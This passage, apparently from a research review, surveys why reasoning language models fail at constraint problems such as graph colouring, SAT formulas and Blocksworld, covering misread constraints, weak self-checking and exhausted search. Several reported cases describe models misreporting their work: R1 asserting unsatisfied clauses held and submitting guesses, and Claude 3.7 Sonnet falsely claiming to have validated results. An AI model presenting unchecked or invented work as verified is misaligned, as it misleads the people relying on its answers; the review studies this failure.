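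They therefore repeated the test on 711 colourable graphs with 19 or 20 edges, giving each graph to both models five times. Among graphs with the same number of edges, the models tended to make *fewer* errors on those that were harder to colour without going back. The researchers gave up the earlier explanation, though they don't know why the relationship reversed. Both models still made more errors with 20 edges than with 19. This would be expected if invented edges caused the errors, because an extra edge is more likely to make a graph uncolourable when the graph already has more edges.

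This failed replication makes it less likely that search difficulty explains the results on the adversarial graphs. But it covers only two models and one graph size, and the ease of colouring without backtracking is only one measure of search difficulty.

The largest graphs in the study had twelve vertices and six colours. Heyman and Zylberberg gave 500 of them, half colourable and half not, to the two strongest configurations, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at high effort. Both models got at most a few per cent wrong in either wording, but did much worse than on eight vertices. Most errors were again false-infeasible answers. Most of those answers passed the "would be right" test in every combination of model and wording except Grok in the Math wording, where 9 out of 24 passed. The edge that the models invented most often was now 10–11, or the friendship between Kathy and Larry in the Friends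 wording, which again joined the last two vertices or friends on the list.

More reasoning effort nearly eliminated errors on graphs with eight vertices, but some errors returned on larger graphs. Not every reasoning model, then, misreads small problems at this rate. The study includes no models released after the spring of 2025.

### Dropped edges and misread clauses

Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for dropped edges, because an ignored edge is harder to notice in a trace than a false one. They infer from indirect evidence that dropped edges are much less common than false ones. The main evidence is presumably that the models gave few invalid colourings, which dropped edges tend to produce. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a colouring can respect a dropped edge by luck.

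Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, counted both added and omitted edges. Their tasks include finding the largest group of nodes that all connect to one another, and finding every node within a certain number of steps of a given node. Most of these are not constraint satisfaction problems, but they require the same accurate reading of a graph. o3-mini labelled the mistakes in incorrect responses, and three postgraduate students checked a sample of the labels. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the researchers put the rate of errors in remembering the graph above 21 per cent in two of the three groups of tasks. Mistakes in carrying out the chosen algorithm were more common in those two groups, at 35.3 and 48.6 per cent.

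Zhang and colleagues also lengthened the prompt without changing the problem. The task was to find the heaviest triangle in graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges, and they gave the nodes longer and longer names. The number of triangles to compare stayed the same, but R1's score fell from 100 per cent with 4,000-token prompts to 22 per cent with 64,000-token prompts. This fits the idea that models lose track of what the prompt contains. However, long names also make every later step longer to write, so misreading may not explain the whole fall.

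*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of misreading in tests of models on logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses, and a solution has to satisfy them all. A clause lists several conditions joined by "or", so it holds if at least one of them does. In the format that SAT solvers read, the clause "-2 -9 6" means that variable 2 is false, or variable 9 is false, or variable 6 is true.

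At the start of one trace, R1 stated this rule correctly. Later, after setting variable 6 to false, it came to the clause above, which then required either 2 or 9 to be false. R1 wrote that *both* had to be, reading the "or" as an "and". In another trace, it took "-5 -1" to mean that variables 5 and 1 must both be false. The reasoning model QwQ-32B misread the first clause of a formula in the same way, then corrected itself when it reached the second.

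Like an invented edge, this mistake only adds constraints, so it can't by itself produce an invalid assignment. But it fixes variables that should have stayed free, which may make some later clause impossible to satisfy. The model must then call the formula impossible, go back, or accept an assignment that breaks a clause. Both of R1's traces end with a general assurance that the remaining clauses hold. If any of those clauses did not hold, a proper check against the original formula would have shown it.

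Such assurances may be false. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the mistakes in a sample of responses. Claude found fabricated steps, such as claiming that an unsatisfied clause was satisfied, in 65 per cent of R1's 20 responses to the task of finding a satisfying assignment. Misreading "or" is therefore at most part of the explanation for R1's failures on these formulas.

The traces are only a handful of examples, but Zhao and colleagues also compared scores on the same formulas in different formats. When asked for a satisfying assignment, R1 was 9 points less accurate with the compact format than with ordinary mathematical notation, and QwQ-32B was 10 points less accurate. Since the formulas were logically identical, the difference has to come from how the models handled the notation. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in long reasoning, did worse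 overall but were more consistent across formats. They sometimes rewrote the formula in mathematical notation before starting, which R1 and QwQ seldom did. Format does not always matter, though. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, scores barely changed across four ways of describing the same graphs.

Models sometimes alter a condition that they have evidently read. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. One puzzle concerns a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as *temporary* and worked out the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the classic version.

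Jang and colleagues tried to separate such cases from simple misunderstanding by having a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of a response reflected the stated conditions. On 34 altered AIME problems, QwQ-32B passed this test 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning. But among the responses that passed, 49.2 per cent of QwQ's were right, compared with 59.1 per cent of the other model's. The margins of error overlap because there were so few problems. If the pattern is real, it affects which remedy is likely to work. Changing "permanently" to "temporarily" is still a capture failure, but rereading the prompt may not fix it if the model read the condition correctly and then decided that the user meant something else.

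### Rules that arrive over several turns

In all these experiments, the model gets the whole problem at once. In an ordinary conversation about a timetable or a seating plan, the rules arrive a few at a time, and each new answer has to satisfy the earlier rules too. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, tested this with DRIFT-Bench, a benchmark of 816 logic grids, schedules and seating plans. Each problem runs for four to ten turns and adds one to three constraints per turn.

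After each turn, the system extracted the new constraints and added them to a formal list called the ledger. A solver then checked whether the ledger was consistent and whether the model's answer satisfied it. In the most successful setup, the system sent a faulty answer back to the model up to twice, with a note naming the kind of fault. Kawada ran this on four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

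Even with these repairs, accuracy fell steeply over a conversation. For gpt-oss-120b, it dropped from 93 per cent on the first turn to 40 per cent on the tenth. In 98 to 100 per cent of the remaining errors, depending on the model, the ledger was consistent but the answer broke it. Kawada concludes that the models rarely contradict themselves but do forget what they have agreed to.

The second half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. Every problem in the benchmark has a solution at every turn, so the ledger can become inconsistent only if the system extracts a constraint wrongly. As long as extraction works, any wrong answer must break a consistent ledger. The 98 to 100 per cent therefore shows mainly that extraction worked well. Extraction also seems to have lost few constraints, since losing many would have let some wrong answers satisfy the ledger, and none did.

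Forgetting also doesn't fit well with the repair results. During repair, the prompt contained the ledger and a warning that the model's answer conflicted with it. A model that had merely forgotten a rule should often have been able to correct itself, but gpt-oss-20b reached a correct answer 33.3 per cent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 21.2 per cent and Qwen3-8B only 4.0 per cent. The warning didn't say which rule the answer had broken, so the models still had to find the broken rule themselves. Even so, these results are at least as consistent with a failure to search or check as with forgetting.

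In one published transcript, Qwen3-8B seems to forget a constraint. The user tells it in the first turn to put Karen in seat 3, and in the fourth turn the model, working without a ledger, puts her in seat 4. But it probably has difficulties other than remembering old rules, because in the second turn it seats Charlie next to Frank immediately after the user asks it to keep them apart. In the third turn, it puts Frank in seat 8 at a table with seven seats.

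The fall in accuracy over ten turns may also have a simpler cause, which is that the model has more constraints to satisfy. There are on average 11 to 13 by the last turn, compared with one to three at the start. Separating the effect of the conversation from the effect of having more constraints would require giving the model the same constraints in a single message, and Kawada did not make that comparison.

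*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), another benchmark with almost the same name, tries to separate cases where a model forgets the rules from cases where it breaks rules it remembers. It asks the model to restate the rules at the end of the conversation. Its main measure counts the cases in which the model restates them with at least 80 per cent accuracy but has still broken or stretched one in its proposal. This does not fully separate the two, since the broken rule may be one that the model restated incorrectly.

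### Possible causes

The invented edges are surprising because every true edge is in the prompt, and the prompt and response together are short enough that the model can access all of the text throughout. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest two possible causes, but their experiments don't test either directly.

One possible explanation is that reasoning models don't distinguish well enough between the prompt and their own text. A reasoning trace may mention dozens of graph edges, some only in passing or by mistake. If the model later treats a mistaken mention as part of the prompt, it adds a false edge to the problem it is solving. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that developers could mark each token as belonging to the prompt or the trace, much as models already mark each token's position.

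Several other findings suggest that a prompt loses influence as the text after it grows. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that models followed instructions less well as their chains of thought got longer. Repeating the instruction at the end of the chain improved compliance but made the answers less accurate. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. When reasoning had made a model worse at following instructions, the model generally paid less attention to the constraints while writing its answer. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave language models pairs of different prompts followed by identical text, and found that the difference between the internal states produced by the two prompts shrank as the text went on. Much of that work used a small model, and the text was written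 by a person, not the model.

Fading of this kind explains dropped constraints better than invented ones. If part of the edge list had faded, a model should miss edges at least as often as it adds them, but most of the graph-colouring errors were the kind that extra edges produce. Length alone can't be the cause either, because o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made far fewer errors at higher reasoning effort, which normally means a longer trace.

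The other suggestion is that models represent numbers or orderings poorly and mix up high-numbered items. This would explain why the edge they invented most often changed from 6–7 to 10–11 when the graphs grew. But the sample prompts list the edges in numerical order, so the edge between the two highest-numbered vertices always comes last when it exists. The models may have trouble with high numbers, or they may add this edge because such lists usually end with it. Shuffling the edges would help to distinguish these explanations.

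Some indirect evidence suggests that models can have difficulty with positions in a list. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) includes a task in which the model must find a name by its position. Giving Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite the whole prompt twice raised its accuracy from 21.33 to 97.33 per cent. Adding the same amount of meaningless padding did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content. These gains were for models answering without reasoning. A reasoning model can copy the edge list into its trace before it starts colouring, so it may gain less from a second copy in the prompt.

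## The view that models fail to check their answers

According to the checking view, models are decent at proposing answers but unreliable at checking them. In graph colouring, comparing a finished colouring with the edge list exposes any conflict, whether it came from a failed search, a guess or a slip in writing out the answer. So a model that has the right constraints but presents an invalid answer as correct either skipped the check or got it wrong.

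Models fail to check their answers even when they could write a program to do so. Pati and colleagues tested twelve models with Python available, and each still submitted between 32 and 83 invalid solutions to the hard problems.

False-infeasible answers are harder to explain by a failure to check, because an answer of "impossible" contains no assignment to check. Poor checking can cause such an answer only if the model finds a valid assignment and rejects it, as GPT-4 often did.

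### GPT-4 as its own critic

The best-known experiments predate reasoning models. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. The colouring problems used small graphs and allowed only the minimum number of colours. In Blocksworld, the task is to restack blocks through a sequence of moves, each legal only under certain conditions. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions and properties renamed, so common sense about blocks doesn't help.

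In the self-criticism loop, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged in a separate prompt whether it was right. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with all the earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a second arrangement, a sound checker judged the answers instead, and its feedback either said only that the answer was wrong or named the first error. In the simplest arrangement, GPT-4 got the original prompt repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or GPT-4 had made 15 attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

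| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, bare "wrong" | Sound checker, first error named | Asking again, up to 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-criticism improved GPT-4's results on Blocksworld and worsened them on the other three tasks. The sound checker improved results on all four, and GPT-4 kept most of that gain when it simply tried again without feedback. With 150 attempts, it solved 70 per cent of the Game of 24 problems. Picking the most common of 15 answers, with no checker, did about as well as a single attempt. So GPT-4 often produced the right answer, but only in a minority of its attempts, and a checker was needed to identify it.

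Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the feedback matters little holds for colouring but not for Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, the model solved 87 per cent of the problems when told the first error, but only 60 per cent when told just that its answer was wrong. The moves in a plan happen in order, so a model that knows which move fails first can tell which part of the plan to keep. The vertices in a colouring have no such order, and changing one to fix a conflict can easily create another.

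The researchers also tested GPT-4 purely as a judge, by giving it finished answers to accept or reject.

| Problem | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5 | 97.1 |

On colouring problems, GPT-4 accepted 4.2 per cent of the right answers and 6.5 per cent of the wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, slight evidence that a colouring was invalid. It judged 72.4 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with the 76.4 per cent that a program would have achieved by rejecting them all.

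Some of GPT-4's errors in the Game of 24 were verification failures, in which it calculated an expression's value correctly but still gave the wrong verdict. Given expressions that do equal 24, it calculated the value as 24 for 81.6 per cent but marked only 79.1 per cent as correct. It also judged 95.5 per cent of random expressions correctly, but only 71 per cent of those it had produced itself as answers.

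An earlier version of the colouring experiment shows how much bad judging can lower a score. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 produced a valid colouring at some point in 40 of 100 self-criticism runs but never recognised one. In 39 of those runs, it claimed a conflict that did not exist and carried on. In the other, the valid colouring came after the last check and became the final answer by default. GPT-4 approved a colouring in only four runs, and all four colourings were invalid. With the same attempts, a sound checker that stopped each run at a valid colouring would have raised the score from 1 to 40.

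False criticism also did damage. When the researchers told GPT-4 that a randomly chosen, correctly coloured edge was wrong, it changed the colours to "fix" that edge 94 per cent of the time, exactly as often as it fixed a real error.

### Invented edges in the check

To see what GPT-4 was getting wrong, Stechly and colleagues had it judge 500 colourings, five for each of the 100 graphs. The first was correct, and the second was the correct colouring with one vertex changed to match a neighbour, which created about two conflicts on average. The third had no conflicts but used too many colours, the fourth was random, and the fifth was an answer GPT-4 had given earlier. If a colouring was wrong, GPT-4 had to name the edges whose ends had the same colour.

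GPT-4 accepted only 2 of the 100 correct colourings. In 72 of the 100, it objected to at least one edge that was not in the graph, typically by claiming that an edge joined two vertices of the same colour. In 29, it named a real edge but misstated the colour of a vertex. Over all 500 colourings, it invented edges in 256 and misstated colours in 107. Invented edges were rarest in the random colourings, at 26 out of 100. Those colourings had more than seven real conflicts each on average, so even an objection made without careful checking had a good chance of naming a real one.

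This failure to check was therefore partly a failure to read the problem correctly. Heyman and Zylberberg later found the same error in reasoning models, but when the models were solving colouring problems rather than checking answers. The 95.8 per cent rejection rate only partly supports the checking view, because a model that compares colours flawlessly but misreads the edge list would produce many of the same rejections.

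GPT-4 may also have invented the edges to justify a verdict it had already reached. The prompt told it to reply with a fixed phrase if the colouring was right, and otherwise to point out the conflicting vertices. This left no room to go through the edges before answering. If GPT-4 was inclined towards "wrong" from the start, it had to name an edge, and two vertices of the same colour would be the natural choice.

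Results from a second prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, partly support this. GPT-4 rejected 60.2 per cent of right colourings, down from 95.8 per cent. But it accepted 10.7 per cent of wrong ones, up from 6.5 per cent, and the full loop with this checker solved none of the 100 problems. Even a modest rate of false acceptance adds up in a loop, since a checker that accepts 10.7 per cent of wrong colourings would accept at least one of 15 independent wrong candidates about 82 per cent of the time. In Game of 24, where a check is one short calculation, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy as a judge from 87.0 to 98.8 per cent, and the loop's score rose from 3 to 32.

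### Checking one move at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) replied to these results with a better-designed check in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They used models from October 2024, again without o1-style training. They prompted the model to go through a plan one action at a time, copying out the action's conditions from the problem's definition, testing whether they held, and then writing down the resulting state. If the model found a fault, it tried again, up to ten times.

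On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent when it checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. With a sound outside program doing the checking instead, accuracy was 91.5 per cent, so the model's own checks were nearly as useful on these problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0 to 89.5 per cent with a simpler version of the method. Even on Mystery Blocksworld, accuracy rose from 22.3 to 37.8 per cent.

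Most of the gain came from the detailed instructions. On problems with three to seven blocks, the full instructions raised accuracy from about 56 per cent to 79.5 per cent. The researchers then removed the definition of the legal moves, the three numbered steps and finally the order to verify each action, leaving only a request to check the plan by reasoning about it. Accuracy after ten rounds was then 57.5 per cent, so the request to check had almost no effect on its own. Copying out each rule before applying it may have helped both by making the model do the test and by making it reread the constraint, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

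The result weakens any claim that language models can't check their own answers, but Blocksworld was the one domain in which GPT-4's self-criticism had already helped, and Bohnet and colleagues did not test graph colouring. On the three-to-seven-block problems, the loop reached 92.7 per cent with an outside checker, 13 points higher than with the model's own checks. The model's remaining mistakes were also the opposite of GPT-4's on colouring, since it rarely rejected a good plan but did accept bad ones. Accepting a bad plan is worse for anyone relying on the answer, because the loop then stops and returns that plan as verified.

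Models have since become better at planning, and the best now compete with dedicated planning programs, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025).

### Rechecking in reasoning traces

Reasoning models check their work without being prompted. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) studied 400 of R1's traces, using GPT-4o to label the stages. R1 typically restates the goal, reaches a first answer, and then reviews it in a series of cycles. Some of these cycles try a new approach, but many return to a point R1 has already settled, which the paper calls rumination. When asked how much cloth a robe needs if it takes two bolts of blue and half that much white, R1 correctly reached three, then reconsidered several times what "half that much" referred to. On mathematics problems, its traces became more repetitive as the problems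 got harder.

One of their examples comes close to a constraint problem. The task is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. To check, it fixed Pierre's seat and put Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, which gave 240. It went back and forth between the two figures, and by the twentieth cycle it was getting 480. The second method gave 240 because it added a constraint that isn't in the problem, that Pierre must sit between the other two. R1 therefore misread the problem while checking, as GPT-4 did in many of its checks, and the mistake cast doubt on a correct answer.

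Reasoning models rarely change their answers when they recheck them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, including an updated R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. They identified each candidate answer in a trace and compared it with the next. The later answer confirmed the earlier one more than 90 per cent of the time, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent of the reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up between 17 and 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

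These figures understate how useful the checks are. Many of the confirmations were of correct first answers, which a good checker should confirm. If a model's first answer is right 80 per cent of the time and rechecking adds 3 points, rechecking has fixed about 15 per cent of the model's errors, which is poor but better than nothing. The method also doesn't count mistakes that the model catches before its first answer.

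A result from Kang and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They trained two smaller models on traces cut off after the first, second or later candidate answer, up to the sixth. The models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from corrections. Training on text full of rechecking made the models better at solving problems but hardly any better at catching mistakes afterwards.

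These results all concern mathematics, where the final answer is often a single number that is hard to check without solving the problem again. A colouring or timetable can be checked directly against the rules. Reasoning models may therefore benefit more from rechecking a timetable than these results suggest, if they check each rule instead of repeating the argument that produced the timetable.

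### Reasoning models as judges

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating Stechly's tests with reasoning models. The study had 37 open models judge finished solutions to nine kinds of problem, two of which, sudoku and 3-SAT, are constraint problems. The models had up to 72 billion parameters and included Qwen3 and the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models. Each model received the problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and gave a verdict.

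Lu and colleagues measure how much a judge is worth by what would happen if a model kept generating answers until the judge accepted one. Let $a$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

$$p = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f},$$

and the judge's gain is $p - a$. The gain is positive only if $t$ is greater than $f$. For a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, a judge that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises accuracy to about 82 per cent. GPT-4's figures for colouring, with $a = 0.16$, give $p = 0.11$, so even with unlimited attempts its approval would have made matters worse.

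The gain from judging their own answers was minimal for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. It was larger when they judged other models in the same family, and largest when they judged models from other families. Judges were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembled their own solutions. Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after the training that makes them assistants and reasoners. After this training, the models rejected fewer of their own right answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and the gain from self-checking fell. They improved substantially as judges of models from other families.

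Reasoning training improves models' judgments of other models' answers, which suggests that it does not make them worse at checking. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models use phrases such as "let me check" in 96 and 73 per cent of their answers, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so their answers have been through one round of checking before the judging starts. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and catches 80 while solving. A second check of the same kind will probably miss most of the remaining 20, and the model's measured rate of false acceptance would then be very high, even though it had caught four-fifths of its mistakes. Whether or not reasoning training makes models worse at checking, another look by the same model adds little, and a different model is a better judge.

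Sudoku and 3-SAT were among the tasks where judging was most accurate relative to solving, and where it helped most. Lu and colleagues attribute this to solutions to both being much quicker to check than to find. On factual questions, by contrast, judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. These results are the best evidence that the asymmetry between finding and checking has some bearing on language models, although Stechly and colleagues expected it to be irrelevant to them.

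The study does not cover o1 or the full R1, and it limited each response to 8,192 tokens. Its comparison of models before and after training also averages over all nine kinds of problem. There appears to be no published test in which o1, R1 or any leading model of 2026 judges a large set of given colourings, as GPT-4 did. Since reasoning models still invent edges when they solve colouring problems, they would probably invent some when checking colourings too, though much less often than GPT-4.

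### Proof steps and lists of constraints

The best evidence against the checking view comes from mathematical proofs. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from 200 of the solutions and marked 58 per cent of the steps correct. When the models judged their own solutions, on all but a few problems they graded a larger share of steps accurately than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. Some prompting methods are based on this assumption, including the one in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025).

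However, the comparison favours checking. A model that marks every step as correct will agree with the experts on exactly the steps it got right, so its score as a judge equals its score as a solver without any checking. If 30 per cent of a solution's steps are right, tossing a coin would judge about 50 per cent of them correctly. A model scores higher as a judge than as a solver whenever it flags more wrong steps than right ones.

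A fairer measure in the same study averages the share of correct steps that a judge accepts with the share of wrong steps that it rejects, so that guessing scores 50. GPT-5 scored 86.5, o3 78.7, R1 68.9 and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, 56.2. The weakest judges accepted nearly everything, the opposite of GPT-4's failure with colourings. Reasoning for longer helped a good deal, but taking a majority vote among many short checks did not, at least for the one small model the researchers tried it on. By this measure GPT-5 is a good judge of proofs, and reasoning training appears to have made a real difference.

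Even these scores may overstate how well the models find errors. The experts counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, so a judge that found the first error could reject much of what followed without examining it. When asked for the first wrong step, GPT-5 scored 70.6 and R1 54.2.

Skill with proofs may also not carry over to lists of constraints. The reasoning in a proof is written out, so a judge can often spot a step that skips a case or cites a theorem that doesn't apply. A colouring with one conflict looks just like a valid one, and a judge can find the conflict only by going through the edges. If it skips or misreads the conflicting edge, nothing else reveals the error. The lists can also be long. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* have about nine steps each, while the graphs that GPT-4 judged averaged 24 edges, and a real staff roster can have hundreds of rules. Knowledge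 of mathematics helps a judge check a proof, but checking constraints mostly takes accurate copying, and the invented edges came from copying errors.

In other ways lists should be easier, because each comparison is trivial and none depends on the one before. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that reasoning models catch errors more often on easier problems, but it ranked problems by how hard they are to solve, and a hard colouring problem may have an answer that is easy to check. Running the 500-colouring test on a current model, with graphs of increasing size, would show which of these effects is stronger. The edges the model named in its objections would also show how often it failed to compare the colours and how often it misread the graph.

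## The view that the search gives out

A model can read every constraint correctly and be able to recognise a valid answer, yet fail because it never finds one. Each extra true-or-false variable doubles the number of possible assignments, and the model has to work through them in writing with a limited number of tokens. On this view, an invalid timetable is the best one the model had when it stopped, and the model answers "impossible" when it has stopped finding new things to try.

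If search is the problem, errors should become more common as valid answers become rarer, and failed traces should end in guesses or leave possibilities unexplored. Giving the model more tokens should help more than having it reread the prompt. GPT-5.5 fits this description on the hard set of *MathConstraint*, where half of its failures reached the token limit. The errors of o1-mini and R1 on graph colouring fit it less well, since Heyman and Zylberberg could not replicate their own finding that poor exploration explained them.

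### Random 3-SAT and its hard region

Researchers who want to control how much search a problem needs often use random 3-SAT. Each clause in a 3-SAT formula joins three conditions with "or". To make a random formula, a program randomly picks the variables in each clause and whether each condition is met by true or false, with equal probability.

The difficulty depends largely on the ratio of clauses to variables, $\alpha = m/n$. A random assignment breaks a given clause only if it gets all three conditions wrong, which happens one time in eight. A formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses therefore has, on average,

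$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

solutions. With ten variables and ten clauses, that is about 269 of the 1,024 assignments. With 43 clauses it is about three, and with 80 clauses it is about 0.02, so nearly all such formulas are unsatisfiable.

Large formulas change abruptly from almost always solvable to almost never solvable at a ratio of about 4.267. Well below this threshold, a solver soon finds one of the many solutions. Well above it, almost any choice soon leads to a contradiction, so the solver can quickly prove that no solution exists. Near the threshold, in the hard region, the solver may make many choices before it meets a contradiction and has to go back, and its running time peaks. The change is more gradual in small formulas, and a program can test all 1,024 assignments of ten variables almost instantly at any ratio.

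### R1 on formulas with up to ten variables

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave about 5,000 random formulas to R1 and to four models without comparable reasoning training. The formulas had up to ten variables and clause-to-variable ratios from 1 to 11. The models had to find a satisfying assignment or state that none existed. One version of the task listed the clauses as numbers. Another turned each clause into a person with likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose which foods to order so that everyone got something they liked or avoided something they disliked.

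In the hard region, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. R1 also did worse there, but it was still more accurate than the other models were on the *easy* formulas. On solvable formulas, the other models were more accurate when there were more solutions, as they would be if they were guessing. R1's accuracy barely depended on the number of solutions.

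The other models' recovery at high ratios may not involve search either. Formulas with many clauses are nearly always unsatisfiable, so a model can do well by answering "impossible" whenever the formula is long. Hazra and colleagues suspect that some models did this. Guessing could produce the whole curve, with high scores at both ends and low ones in the middle, though it would not explain R1's results so easily.

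R1's traces look much more like search. It sets a variable, works out what follows, and goes back when it meets a contradiction, sometimes directly to the choice that caused it. It also uses some of SAT solvers' rules of thumb, such as starting with variables that appear often. In the comparison trace, GPT-4o goes through the clauses making one choice after another and never goes back.

But R1's search is unreliable. It sometimes stops with branches unexplored, overlooks a clause, or treats a variable as still set after backtracking past the point where it was set. These errors matter because R1 has to rule out whole groups of assignments by deduction, and one false deduction can rule out every solution. Its limit of 32,000 reasoning tokens allows about 31 tokens for each of 1,024 assignments, which is enough to write them all down but not to check each one against dozens of clauses.

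This happened in one of the traces that Hazra and colleagues print, for a formula with ten variables and 30 clauses. After several rounds of backtracking, R1 concluded that the formula was probably unsatisfiable because every path it had tried led to a contradiction. Setting variable 7 to true and the other nine to false satisfies all 30 clauses. R1 had already set 7 to true and 5, 9 and 10 to false, and was trying 4 as false, when it reached a clause that requires 10 to be false, 5 to be true, or 4 to be true. The clause already held because 10 was false, but R1 still wrote that 5 had to be true, which contradicted its earlier choice. It then abandoned that branch, which contained the solution, and tried another.

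R1 had a solution within reach but lost it by misreading a clause. For that one step, it worked from "5 or 4", a stricter rule than the clause in the prompt, much like the invented edges in graph colouring. It also gave up before it had covered the possibilities, which makes the trace look like a search failure. A longer search might have found another solution, but R1 would also have found one by reading the clause correctly. The researchers chose this single trace to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often the two problems occur together.

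The length of R1's traces also doesn't match how hard a formula is for a solver. R1 wrote more as the ratio of clauses to variables rose, and its traces stayed long well above the threshold, where solvers finish quickly. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 often tried several strategies there before concluding that a formula had no solution.

### When R1 settles for a guess

*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 on a much wider range of problems. Its benchmark, NPPC, can generate 25 kinds of NP-complete problem at increasing levels of difficulty. Every problem has a solution, and the model has to produce one, so it can't earn credit by guessing "yes" or "no". The main tests used 12 of the 25 kinds, with 90 problems at each of ten levels.

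On 3-SAT, R1's accuracy declined more slowly than any other model's, but was still at most 15 per cent at the last level. The low scores at the top levels are partly by design, because Yang and colleagues calibrated the scale so that models would solve more than 90 per cent of problems at level 1 and fewer than 10 per cent at level 10. R1's traces are more informative than its scores about why it failed.

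In one case, R1 had to build a short string containing a set of given strings. It wrote that, because of the time it had spent, it would make "an educated guess", and it gave a string of 20 letters while noting that some of the given strings might be missing. In another case, it had to choose nodes in a graph so that every edge had at least one chosen end. R1 wrote that checking each edge would take too long, and it reasoned instead about what was likely in a graph of 40 nodes. Elsewhere it tried to adapt the solution to a worked example in the prompt, although the example had different edges. It also repeated several times that node 8 appeared in many edges, without making progress.

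R1 submitted its guess at the string despite flagging that it might break the rules, so this wasn't a verification failure. Better checking would not have given R1 a solution, though it might have led it to report that it had none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures in the same benchmark were more often verification failures, in which it skipped detailed calculations and then wrongly stated that it had validated the result.

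Yang and colleagues don't report how often R1 guessed, but Chen and colleagues counted similar behaviour on the cryptograms in *LR2Bench*. A cryptogram replaces each letter of a quotation with another, and the solver has to recover the original. They read 50 responses each from R1 and QwQ-32B. R1 settled for its most likely answer in 39 of its responses. QwQ-32B gave up and supplied only part of the answer in 26, and ran out of context (the total text it can handle at once) in another 15.

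R1 probably didn't guess because it was running out of tokens. It wrote an average of about 10,300 tokens per cryptogram, only 6 per cent more than its average for the other five kinds of puzzle, and it completed every answer. Its training may have encouraged guessing, since a guess is sometimes rewarded as a correct final answer but an admission of failure never is. Cryptograms also require a good sense of which phrases are likely, so R1 may give up on them more readily than on a timetable, where the rules narrow the options.

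### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

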